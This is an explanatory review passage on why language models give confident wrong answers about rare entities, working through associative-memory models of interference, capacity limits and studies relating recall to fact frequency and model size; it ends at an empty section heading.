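# Interference between stored facts as a cause of confabulation about rare entities

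## Wrong answers about rare entities and the explanations offered

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer many factual questions correctly, but they often give confident wrong answers about people, places and works that few texts mention. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular models, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), of which Kalai is the first author, reports the answers. ChatGPT gave the title "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and placed the dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title and placed it at Harvard in 2005, while Llama gave a third title and placed it at MIT in 2007. All three titles and years were wrong, as the dissertation dates from 2001.

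These answers are confabulations, meaning fluent, confident and false answers to factual questions, given without intent to deceive. Many papers call them hallucinations. Some other errors look similar to the user but arise differently. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered two or three. The question contained everything needed for the right answer, so the model made a mistake in working it out. A summary that contradicts its source document is another kind of error, because the model could have checked the document. The dissertation title was not in the prompt, so the model had to rely on what it had retained from training, and it gave a false title.

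The word "confabulation" comes from medicine, where it refers to the false memories that patients with severe memory loss use to fill gaps, usually believing them. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, prefer it to "hallucination" because a hallucination is a false perception and a language model perceives nothing. They do not count a model as confabulating when it repeats an error from its training data, because it is misinformed. That exclusion makes sense for a study of memory, since the model has recalled the false statement accurately.

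Researchers also disagree about which errors count as confabulation. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* reserves the word for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may correctly name KRAS G12C on one attempt and wrongly name KRAS G12D on the next. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use a stricter definition, counting an error as confabulation only if no rephrasing, instruction or sampling setting recovers the right answer. NIST, the US standards agency, uses a looser definition in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) that includes output that departs from the prompt or contradicts an earlier statement. A definition between these two works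 best for studying causes, because the loose one would include unfaithful summaries and the strict one would exclude every error where the weights hold the fact but a particular wording fails to retrieve it. Interference is easiest to suspect in those excluded errors.

### How a model answers from its weights

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. Its weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts. Parametric memory is the set of facts that a model can produce from its weights alone, without using search or documents in the prompt. The dissertation question tested parametric memory, but it would mostly test the search if web search were switched on.

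Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an answer. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) gives the example of George Washington as the subject, birth year as the relation and 1732 as the answer. A transformer turns each token of the question into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network works on each position separately.

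Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, describe how a model processes a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", which it should complete with "Apple". In the early layers, the feed-forward networks add many attributes associated with Beats Music to the vector at the subject's last token. The relation, "is owned by", then passes to the last position in the prompt. In the upper layers, attention uses the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector. The model then scores every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens in the models studied) and converts the scores into probabilities. In the simplest setting, it outputs the highest-scoring token.

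Some token always scores highest, however weak the evidence for it. The final step does not distinguish a token that scores high because the weights store the fact strongly from one that only scores higher than other weak candidates. "I don't know" is also a string of tokens, so the model produces it only if it outscores the alternatives.

The relation in a prompt takes effect earlier in the network than the subject does. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) found that for a prompt like "The capital of France is", the relation controls the last position well before the country does, so the network starts predicting a capital before it predicts Paris in particular. This may partly explain why confabulations are so often of the right type. If the relation comes through and the subject contributes little, the output can still look like a dissertation title. This is conjecture, since Agarwal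 did not study errors, but Nichani and colleagues prove something close to it for a simplified network, which goes through a stage of training in which its answers depend only on the relation.

### Many facts in the same weights

An ordinary database keeps each record in its own place, and reading one record leaves the others alone. An associative memory returns a value when it receives a key, and it holds all its pairs in the same set of weights. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) offers an everyday example: Paris is a key, and the Eiffel Tower is the value that it calls to mind. In a language model, the key is the internal vector that stands for the subject of the question, and the value is the vector that stands for its answer. To store a pair, training adds a pattern to a grid of numbers that already carries all the other pairs. To read one,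 the model multiplies the grid by a key and compares the result with each possible answer. (Attention also uses vectors called keys and values, but those belong to the current prompt and disappear once the answer is complete.)

The comparison with real networks goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which pointed out that a feed-forward layer has almost the same mathematical form as a key-value memory. The layer's keys respond to patterns in the input, and its values make particular next words more likely.

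The overlap of two keys is their similarity, measured by the inner product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) have zero overlap, so reading one fact retrieves none of the other's value. The keys (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have an overlap of 0.8, so reading either fact also retrieves much of the other's value. Names that look alike are one likely source of overlap. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) isolates this source by comparing invented place names that resemble real ones, such as "Bergadena" (a cross between Bergamo and Pasadena), with ones that don't, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Real rare names can overlap too, because a model often reads them in pieces. In an example from Geva and colleagues, the model receives the name of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea as "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea", and has to build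 a vector for Mennea from fragments that also appear in other names and words.

A space has room for only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so a flat plane has room for two. Representing more features or facts than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it forces some of their directions to overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), the usual reference for the idea, includes a small network that fits five features into two dimensions by arranging them as a pentagon. This arrangement is useful when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at once. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that one feature disturbs the reading of another only if both are present in the same input, and that a suitable decoder can suppress disturbances that are small and rare.

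In the simplest associative memory, every stored pair contributes to every reading in proportion to its overlap with the key, even if the pair is irrelevant to the question. When a question is about one dissertation, the traces of other dissertations in the weights also affect the answer. The argument from superposition to interference between facts therefore has to cover the weights as well as the features active at a given moment, and the two are easy to confuse.

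Real networks are also less orderly than a single grid. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, found that completing "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" takes several layers, not all adjacent, and that a different set of layers can often do the same job. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, depart further from the key-value picture. They describe a subject's vector as a sum of the vectors for its answers, such as birthplace and occupation, with the feed-forward network only selecting the answer that fits the relation. Crowding would then presumably occur more among the answers inside one subject's vector than between subjects in a shared store, and the interference hypothesis would need restating.

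### The long tail

A few facts appear in a great many documents and most appear in very few, a pattern known as the long tail. Under Zipf's law, the usual approximation, an item's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the hundredth most common item appears about a hundredth as often as the first. Among academic topics, for example, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, counted about 1.2 million scholarly works on climate change and 32 on school dropout prevention in rural areas.

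A rare entity, or long-tail entity, is a person, place, work or other named thing that the training data seldom mention. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) acknowledge in their review, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that there is no agreed cut-off. Even a festival that millions of people celebrate is rare in this sense if hardly anyone has written about it online. Well-documented subjects also have rare facts. For example, a researcher's papers may circulate widely while the title of their dissertation appears in only a handful of documents.

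Frequency matters because each time a model is trained on a statement, its weights shift slightly towards reproducing it. A rare fact produces few of these shifts, and later training on other material can partly undo them.

### The interference hypothesis and its rivals

According to the interference hypothesis, many facts share the same weights and have overlapping keys, so a question about a rare entity activates a weak signal for the right answer along with signals from other facts, some much stronger. When those other signals give a wrong answer the highest score, the model produces it as fluently as it would the right one.

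The interference explanation has two versions. Smith and colleagues treat interference as background noise from everything else in memory. In their account, a fact's signal grows with its frequency, so the rarest facts are the first to fall below the noise, which shrinks as the model gets larger. The other version attributes errors to particular neighbours, which are facts with similar keys that supply their own answer or part of it. *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy* (2025) describes how a memory can settle on a state that resembles two or more stored facts but matches none of them. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the term "memory interference" to citations that mix up papers with similar titles and authors, including highly cited papers, so in this version rarity makes a fact more vulnerable but is not strictly necessary. Errors caused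 by a strong neighbour should be traceable to a true fact about something else, while those caused by background noise should have no particular origin.

Interference is one of several proposed mechanisms, and Badhe and colleagues list others at every stage from pretraining to the choice of output words. The simplest alternative is that the training data never contained the fact, and a model has nothing from which to infer a detail as arbitrary as a birthday. The data may also have contained the fact when the model had too little memory to store it all. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that a model short of capacity will accept many plausible non-facts as facts. Kalai and colleagues also blame incentives, since most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so optimising a model for them rewards guessing. The model may also fail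 to recognise that a name is unknown to it, and so answer questions beyond what *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* calls its knowledge boundaries. Or the question may not match the form in which the model learned the fact, as when the training text names a person's mother and the question names the mother and asks for her child.

Each of these explanations can hold for some errors, and several can apply to the same error. To confabulate, a model must fail to rank the right answer first and must answer anyway. Missing data, small memory, interference and a mismatched question mainly help explain why the right answer isn't ranked first. Rewarded guessing and unrecognised names help explain why the model doesn't abstain. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew,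 and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Better scoring rules might lead a model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but they would not enable it to give the correct date.

It is still unclear what share of errors each explanation accounts for, and how anyone could find out. The wrong answer alone seldom shows which explanation is right. ChatGPT's title for the dissertation could be a mixture of other people's titles or a guess at something that fits Kalai's field, and it would read the same either way. Telling the explanations apart requires comparisons for which they predict different outcomes. If a model can give the right title in another context, such as when completing the sentence in which it originally appeared, then missing data is unlikely to be the reason for the error. The title of *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) refers to this contrast between facts a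 model lacks and facts it fails to retrieve. If errors increase with the number of facts the model has to hold, regardless of how similar the names are, small memory is the more likely cause. If the number of facts stays the same and errors increase only when the names resemble one another, as Bergadena resembles Bergamo, the evidence favours interference.

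## How overlap between stored facts can produce a wrong answer

The simplest mathematical model of interference treats the memory as one square grid of numbers, a matrix W. Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories*, study this model as a stand-in for the inner layers of a transformer. Each fact i has a key vector kᵢ for its subject and a value vector uᵢ for its answer, both with d entries. Multiplying every entry of the value by every entry of the key gives a d-by-d table, the outer product uᵢkᵢᵀ. The memory is a weighted sum of these tables:

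W = w₁u₁k₁ᵀ + w₂u₂k₂ᵀ + … + wₙuₙkₙᵀ

The number wᵢ is the strength of fact i, and it grows with the fact's frequency in the training data. When a question about subject x arrives, the model gives every candidate answer y a score:

s(y | x) = u_yᵀ W k_x = Σᵢ wᵢ (u_y · uᵢ)(kᵢ · k_x)

Each stored fact contributes to the score of y its strength, times the similarity between its answer and y, times the overlap between its key and the key of x. If all vectors have length 1, the fact in question adds exactly its own strength to the score of the right answer, which is the signal. The rest of the sum is crosstalk, which can lower the right answer's score and also gives scores to wrong answers.

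The margin is the score of the right answer minus the highest score among the wrong answers. Recall fails when the margin drops below zero, which can happen even when the fact is stored in W at full strength.

### One strong neighbour

Suppose the memory holds a rare fact of strength 1 and a frequent fact of strength 5, whose keys overlap by 0.3 and whose answers do not overlap. For a question about the rare subject, the right answer scores 1 and the frequent fact's answer scores 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. The right answer's margin is therefore −0.5, and the model gives the frequent fact's answer. The model recalls the rare fact correctly only if the overlap is below 0.2, because at 0.2 both answers score 1.

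The overlap harms recall of the rare fact but hardly affects recall of the frequent one. For a question about the frequent subject, the right answer gets a score of 5 and the rare fact's answer gets 0.3.

The wrong answer is specific and also plausible, because subjects with similar keys are probably similar in other ways too. Asked about an obscure physicist's dissertation, a model might give the title of a famous namesake's dissertation.

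A difference in strength makes such errors easier but isn't necessary. Cabannes and colleagues sketch a case with three equally strong facts, in which two neighbours have similar answers and so support each other. For example, if both neighbours' keys overlap with the key in question by 0.6, and their answers have a similarity of 0.8, either neighbour's answer scores 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 1.08, which beats a right answer that scores 1.

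### Many weak neighbours

Recall can also fail when no single neighbour is close. Two random unit vectors in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, or about 0.03 for d = 1,000, with either sign. An unrelated fact contributes the product of two such overlaps to an unrelated answer, or about 0.001. These contributions have random signs and largely cancel, but the typical size of their sum still grows with the square root of their number. A million facts of strength 1 therefore produce crosstalk with a standard deviation of about 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, as large as the signal. Roughly 16% of the wrong answers then score above 1. If each fact has its own answer, that is about 160,000 wrong answers, and the right answer has practically no chance of scoring highest.

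Frequent facts make this worse for all other facts. Each fact adds to the variance of the noise in proportion to the square of its strength, so if 1% of the million facts have strength 10 instead of 1, those 10,000 facts contribute as much variance as the whole million did before. The total variance doubles and the standard deviation rises to about 1.4. The strong facts are mostly still recalled correctly, because their own answers score around 10 and the highest of a million noisy scores is around 7. The weak facts are lost, even though no frequent fact resembles any of them.

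These errors are scattered because the wrong answer results from many chance overlaps between stored facts. In a language model, though, the relation being asked about presumably still limits the answer to the right type.

In real questions, many subjects share an answer. If 10,000 people in the memory were born in London, all with strength 1, the score of "London" for an unrelated person has a standard deviation of √(10,000/1,000), or about 3.2. The score is as likely to be far below zero as far above it, but scores vary most for common answers, so those answers should turn up often among the errors. This follows from the error bound that Cabannes and colleagues prove, which depends on the noise in the score of the answer with the most stored strength.

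### Why training is not simple addition

Both examples build the memory by adding facts together. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, instead adjusts the weights to reduce the error on each training example, and it can remove much of the crosstalk. If the model scores the wrong answer highest for the rare fact, the update raises the right answer's score for that key and lowers the wrong one's. With a single strong neighbour, subtracting 1.5 from the frequent answer's score for the rare key would be enough. Because the keys overlap by 0.3, this correction also lowers the frequent fact's own score by 0.45, from 5 to 4.55, which still leaves the model able to recall both facts correctly.

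However, the correction takes time. *Learning Associative Memories with Gradient Descent* (Cabannes, Şimşek and Bietti, 2024) derives equations for how an initially empty memory learns two facts with overlapping keys. The rare fact's margin falls at first if the overlap times the common fact's frequency exceeds the rare fact's frequency, which is the inequality from the worked example with frequencies in place of strengths. As the model learns the common fact, its errors on that fact shrink, and so do the updates that disturb the rare one. With frequencies in the ratio 5 to 1 and an overlap of 0.3, the equations imply that the rare fact starts to recover once the model gives the common answer a probability of about two-thirds. Given enough dimensions and training, the rare fact ends up with a positive margin. Large learning rates cause sudden spikes in the loss early in training.

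Training also reduces the relative differences in strength between frequent and rare facts. At the start, W is close to a sum of the facts weighted by frequency. Later, each fact's margin grows only with the logarithm of its exposure, because the updates shrink as the model becomes confident in the answer. Under the equations for facts that do not overlap, when a rare fact reaches a margin of about 2, a fact 100 times as frequent has a margin of only about 7. Late in training, the imbalance between frequent and rare facts should therefore be milder than document counts suggest.

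When there are more facts than dimensions, it is harder to predict which facts will be lost. In a test with five facts, random vectors and frequencies that fall with rank, Cabannes and colleagues found that a memory with three dimensions favoured the most frequent facts. But they also constructed small cases in which minimising the loss makes the memory lose the most frequent fact. The standard loss rewards the probability given to the correct answer, not whether that answer ranks first, and with too few dimensions, improving one can worsen the other. Rare facts are more exposed to interference, but no theorem guarantees that they are always the ones lost.

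Crosstalk can also be weaker in real networks because a feed-forward layer is not a single matrix. Nichani and colleagues construct a layer whose output resembles the sum above, but with each overlap of keys raised to a power. If that power is 3, an overlap of 0.3 counts as 0.027, and the neighbour of strength 5 scores 0.135 instead of 1.5. An overlap of 0.8 counts as 0.51, which would still give the neighbour a score above 2.5. Such a layer would greatly reduce interference from facts whose keys overlap little, but facts with very similar keys could still interfere.

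Real networks also learn their vectors, whereas most of this theory fixes them at random. In their work on scaling laws, Cabannes and colleagues trained the vectors too and got perfect recall of 100 facts with five possible answers in only two dimensions. Training had grouped subjects with the same answer. They doubt that this solution carries over to a full transformer, where many components share the same vectors and use them to produce different answers. For example, the position of a person's vector has to be a compromise if it is used to recall their birthplace, employer and dissertation title.

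### How many facts fit

Training can cancel overlaps only up to a limit. Nichani and colleagues proved that when the vectors are random and every fact has a different answer, the number of facts a matrix can hold is proportional to d², the number of its entries, apart from logarithmic factors. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact limit for large d. A matrix can recall all n facts if d² is greater than 2n log n, but no training method can produce such a matrix if d² is smaller.

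The formula's limit is the point where the highest score among competing answers reaches 1, the size of the signal. A competing answer's score has a standard deviation of about √n/d, and the highest of n such scores lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above zero. To prove that the limit is attainable, Barnfield and colleagues store most facts by plain addition and reserve a small share of the dimensions to repair those that come out wrong. Without repairs, plain addition provably works only when d² exceeds 8n log n.

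For d = 1,000, these formulas give a capacity of about 13,000 facts with plain addition and about 46,000 with the best possible weights. The million facts in the worked example are more than twenty times the number that any training could make perfectly recallable. The formulas describe the limit of very large d, and the finite networks trained in *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) stored somewhat more than predicted.

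Giorlandino and colleagues also describe how the best memory differs from the plain sum. Addition gives right answers a wide spread of scores, so some win easily and others lose. The optimal weights instead raise each right answer's score just above those of its strongest competitors. Recall is perfect below the memory's storage limit, but beyond it a substantial share of facts fails abruptly. In a nearly full memory, right answers would win by thin margins, so a small change in a key, perhaps from a different wording of the question, might change the answer. That last step is an inference, because the model does not include the wording of questions.

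When the right answer is no longer ranked first, it can still rank near the top. Barnfield and colleagues also study how high right answers can rank in memories that hold too many facts for perfect recall. By their formula, a matrix with d = 1,000 can hold about 123,000 facts while keeping nearly every right answer among the top 1% of candidates. Even when the top-ranked answer is wrong, the memory still contains a good deal of information about the right one, and a more helpful context might recover it. We would expect this from a recall failure rather than from missing knowledge.

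### Rare facts and the choice of optimiser

The capacity results weight all facts equally. Cabannes and colleagues instead assume Zipf-like frequencies, where the x-th most common fact appears with frequency proportional to 1/x^α, and ask how often the memory answers wrongly when questions follow the same distribution. They distinguish errors on facts that never appear in the training sample from errors on facts that appear but don't fit in the memory.

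For α = 2 and unlimited data, the error falls in proportion to 1/d under the best scheme, where d is the memory's width, but only in proportion to the inverse fourth root of d if each fact's strength equals its frequency. Halving the error takes twice the width in the first case and sixteen times the width in the second. The best scheme stores only about the d most frequent facts, all with equal strength, and leaves out the rest. Capacity is roughly d rather than roughly d² because many facts share a few answers in this model. Interference arises when a memory tries to keep the rarer facts too. Under the best scheme, questions about rare entities would fail even without interference, because the facts are absent.

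How close a trained model comes to that scheme depends partly on its optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (Kim, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary stochastic gradient descent with Muon, a newer method that evens out the size of each update across directions so that a few don't dominate. With d = 1,000 and α = 1.5, and ignoring constants and logarithms, a model recalls about the 10 most frequent facts after one step of gradient descent and about the 10,000 most frequent after one step of Muon.

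The number for gradient descent is small because of the strong neighbour effect. The eleventh fact is about 1/36 as frequent as the first, so a chance overlap of 0.03 between their keys is enough for the first fact to drown it out.

This advantage is limited to the start of training. Kim and colleagues find that, over many steps of a simplified version of the updates, both methods approach the same limit at similar rates. They also prove that, with a suitable learning rate, a single Muon step leaves no fact badly wrong, and the facts it fails to recall are close to ties. This result is awkward for the theory of confabulation, since a near tie would show up as hesitation between answers rather than confidence in one. But it applies only to one step from an empty memory, so it provides little evidence about a fact that a finished model has seen four or five times among trillions of words.

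### Answering from the relation alone

These models can also produce a plausible wrong answer without interference. When subjects greatly outnumber relations, the simplified network of Nichani and colleagues goes through a stage in which it answers from the relation alone. Its predictions then match the overall distribution of answers for that relation, so when asked for the capital of France, it names the capital of some country. In a test with 16 subjects, four relations and eight possible answers to each relation, the loss levelled off at log 8, the same loss as guessing among the eight answers, and later fell to zero.

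Nichani and colleagues call this plateau a hallucination stage. Crosstalk cannot cause it, because their proof gives all tokens perpendicular vectors. The plateau occurs because each relation appears more often than each subject, even though all facts are equally frequent, so the model learns the relations sooner. With 16 subjects and four relations, for example, each relation appears four times as often as each subject.

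In *Muon Learns Facts Better*, Li, Di and colleagues (2026) calculated how long the delay lasts. Under gradient descent, learning the subjects takes about √(S/R) times as long as learning the relations, where S and R are the numbers of subjects and relations. With 64 subjects and 16 relations, that ratio is 2. An idealised version of the Muon optimiser brings it close to 1. With an idealised version of Adam, the optimiser used to train many language models, the ratio depends on which vectors represent the tokens, and the subjects can even be learned first. The stage is therefore common in training but not inevitable.

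A rare subject may never leave this stage. The model would have learned what kind of thing a birthplace is, and which birthplaces are common, without having seen enough of this particular person. Neither proof covers that case, since both assume that all subjects are equally frequent. The resulting errors would resemble those from many weak neighbours, because both kinds tend to be common answers and cannot be traced to a source. Changing the name should distinguish them, because a model that ignores the subject gives the same spread of answers for every unfamiliar name, whereas crosstalk depends on the key and should favour different answers for different names.

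### Memories that match nothing stored

The matrix memory can only return answers on its list. Another family of associative memories, dating back to the Hopfield network of 1982, assigns an energy to every possible state. Retrieval starts at the cue and moves downhill in energy until it reaches a low point, which ideally is a stored pattern. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) explains that when the memory holds too many patterns, the low points no longer match the stored ones, so retrieval can end in a state that was never stored.

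According to *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy*, the energy function used in most recent work forms new low points only when the valleys around stored patterns merge, and the memory can then no longer retrieve those patterns exactly. The paper proposes a function that creates extra low points where valleys intersect, while keeping every original pattern retrievable. It calls these extra low points emergent memories and, for images, treats them as a form of creativity. In a store of facts, they would be false memories that coexist with intact true ones.

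Language models don't retrieve facts by settling in this way, so the result is an analogy. But they write most answers one token at a time, and crosstalk at successive tokens could produce a blend without an energy landscape. For example, a model might give a dissertation title that begins like one dissertation's title and ends like another's.

### What is known about overlap in real models

The theory needs an estimate of how much vectors overlap in practice. In a study of superposition and scaling, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the vectors that open language models use for their output tokens and found average squared overlaps close to 1/d, about what random directions would give. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) assumes that different facts have perpendicular vectors, and justifies a relaxed version of this assumption by citing studies that found nearly perpendicular vectors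 in real models.

Neither observation rules out interference. The example with a million weak neighbours already assumes nearly perpendicular vectors, and the noise comes from their number. An average also reveals little about close neighbours, since a single frequent fact with an overlap of 0.3 would not noticeably change the average over a million pairs. But the measurement does constrain the explanation, because in 1,000 dimensions an overlap of 0.3 is more than nine times the typical chance value and would almost never occur at random. A strong neighbour has to come from something the network has learned or received with its input, such as a shared surname or subject area.

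There is much less evidence about the keys of facts than about the vectors of output tokens, which are different from the keys. These works do not establish how much the keys of individual facts overlap in a large model, how a fact's strength after full training depends on its frequency, or whether the facts that a model gets wrong are the ones whose keys overlap with many others. Nichani and colleagues leave open to what extent larger models store facts in this form.

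### Predictions

Interference should make errors more frequent as entities become rarer, but missing data and limited memory capacity should too, so this pattern does little to distinguish between the three explanations.

If interference causes these errors, then among facts that appear equally often in training, the model should make more errors on those with more similar facts, or more strongly stored ones. Missing data alone gives no reason to expect this. If the wrong answer comes from one strongly stored fact, training the same model without that fact should restore the right answer, even though the model sees the rare fact no more often than before.

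Errors should also decline as models become wider. For a fixed number of facts with random keys, doubling the width d halves the noise, so scattered errors should fall quickly. Overlap between names that really are similar may not shrink as much, because a wider model may still represent them similarly. If so, as models widen, a growing share of the remaining errors should be ones where the model gives the answer for a well-known entity with a similar name.

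## How recall changes with the frequency of a fact and the size of the model

Since 2022, researchers have measured how much better models recall common facts than rare ones and how much recall improves with model size. They first studied frequency and size separately, and more recently have combined them in a single formula.

### The first measurements

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, estimated how often a model's training data state the answer to a trivia question. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, for example, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They used software that links names to database entries to search 2.1 terabytes of text. The counts are rough. When the team read one such document for each of 300 questions, a third contained enough to answer the question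 and another 27% contained something relevant.

Accuracy rose steadily with the number of relevant documents, meaning those that mention both the subject of the question and its answer. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly at around ten relevant documents and more than 55% at around 10,000. Among questions with fewer than five relevant documents, accuracy did not correlate with the number of documents that mention only the subject or only the answer.

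People who could see the source text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether having more relevant documents causes higher accuracy. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large collection of web text, then trained it again without the relevant documents for 100 questions in each frequency band, which removed about 30% of the text. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many documents but barely changed on questions that had few, because the first model had mostly failed on those too. The experiment shows that the documents help produce the right answers. It doesn't explain why a model fails on a fact with ten documents, since deleting every document leaves the model with no knowledge of the fact rather than a weak memory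 of it.

A month later, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about entities of widely varying popularity. They measured popularity by the monthly Wikipedia page views of a question's subject, as a proxy for its frequency in training data. The correlation between popularity and accuracy was about 0.1 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters and about 0.4 for the best version of GPT-3, because larger models improved mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and GPT-3 scored 19%. Some of those correct answers were probably guesses, since models often gave the most common answer, such as red for a question about colour, and a person's name can suggest their nationality.

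Kandpal and colleagues found a clearer benefit from size. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the accuracy of the BLOOM models rose linearly with the logarithm of their size, but so slowly that a model would need more than a quintillion (10¹⁸) parameters to match human accuracy if the trend continued.

These two studies counted only right answers. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) separated wrong answers from abstentions by telling 16 models to answer "unsure" when they lacked confidence. It sorted entities by popularity into a head, a torso and a tail, each with a third of the total popularity. More than 99.9% of films fell into the tail.

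GPT-4 answered 40% of head questions correctly, 33% of torso questions and 19% of tail questions. Its rate of wrong answers also fell, from 23% to 20% to 16%, because it said "unsure" more often. Of the questions it attempted, however, it got 37% wrong in the head and 46% wrong in the tail. Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, also became less accurate, but its rate of wrong answers across all questions rose from 30% for the head to 39% for the tail.

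### A formula for size and frequency

Smith and colleagues combined model size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. In OpenAlex, an index of scholarly publications, the topics ranged from energy, with 8.6 million works, to rural school dropout prevention, with 32. SourceVerify, an automated service, checked the resulting 8,913 references against publication databases. A reference gained points for each detail, such as its title, authors or year, that matched a real work, and lost points for each detail that contradicted it. The team multiplied this score by a rating of the reference's relevance to the topic, from another language model, to get a quality score between 0 and 1.

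They fitted the formula to 16 dense models, meaning models that use all their weights for every token, with sizes from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of model parameters in billions, and S is the number of works on the topic, used as a proxy for how often the topic appears in the training data. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and its graph is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid.

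For an 8-billion-parameter model on rural school dropout prevention, the sum in brackets is 1.34 + 0.69 − 5.19 = −3.16, which gives a quality of 0.04. For a 405-billion-parameter model on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, the sum is 3.86 + 2.80 − 5.19 = 1.47, which gives a quality of 0.81. The small model would score 0.26 on climate change, and the large one would score 0.35 on rural dropout prevention.

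According to the formula, a tenfold increase in model size raises quality as much as a roughly 1,650-fold increase in the number of works. A model with 70 billion parameters reaches a quality of 0.5 on topics with about 220,000 works, while a model with 405 billion does so on topics with about 780.

The formula explains 60% of the variance across the 384 combinations of model and topic. Size alone explains 42.1%, and topic frequency adds another 17.8%. Models of the same size can still differ greatly. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 averaged 0.32, while the Qwen3 version of that size averaged 0.05 with its reasoning mode switched off. Training data and methods presumably account for much of that gap.

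The formula also implies that compensating for a fact's rarity takes a large increase in model size. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.9 on rural dropout prevention, although their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Even the lower figure is about 20 times the size of the largest model they tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 0.43 on that topic. Both figures are extrapolated far beyond the sizes of the models used to derive the formula.

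### Three regimes of recall

Smith and colleagues divide the curve into a floor, a ramp and a ceiling. At the floor, models fill in a template. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, produced 215 references, and only 22 were verifiable. Eight of its nine references for political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different surnames for the first authors of 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under all 24 topics.

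A surname that appears under every topic suggests that the model's answer does not depend on the subject, since crosstalk should favour different wrong answers for different topics. Many of the errors at the floor may therefore have little to do with interference, although nobody has tested this on these outputs.

On the ramp, quality rises steadily with the logarithms of model size and frequency. Many references are partly right, and models often name a real paper but get its year, venue or co-authors wrong. The share of fully verified references rose from 30% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 63% for the 70-billion and 72% for the 405-billion. The share that SourceVerify could not verify at all fell from 42% to 18% to 13% across the same three models.

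Quality levels off near the ceiling because the models already get most references right. The closed models Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 scored between 0.76 and 0.81, but DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.85, so the ceiling may be higher than the closed models' scores.

This shape may help explain why the earlier studies disagreed about the effect of model size. When recall of rare facts is near its minimum, a larger model does almost no better, as Mallen and colleagues found, but once recall is slightly higher, each tenfold increase in size noticeably improves it. The comparison is rough because the studies used different questions and measures of rarity.

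Smith and colleagues also looked at which real papers the models recalled. If frequency governs recall, a small model should recall mainly famous papers, and a larger one should add more obscure ones. The median correctly recalled paper had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Across ten models, the median citation count fell by a factor of about 2.2 for each tenfold increase in model size. This evidence is useful because it compares individual papers rather than whole topics. It probably understates the trend, since the team could not find about 10% of the references in OpenAlex, and those were disproportionately obscure.

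### The signal-to-noise argument

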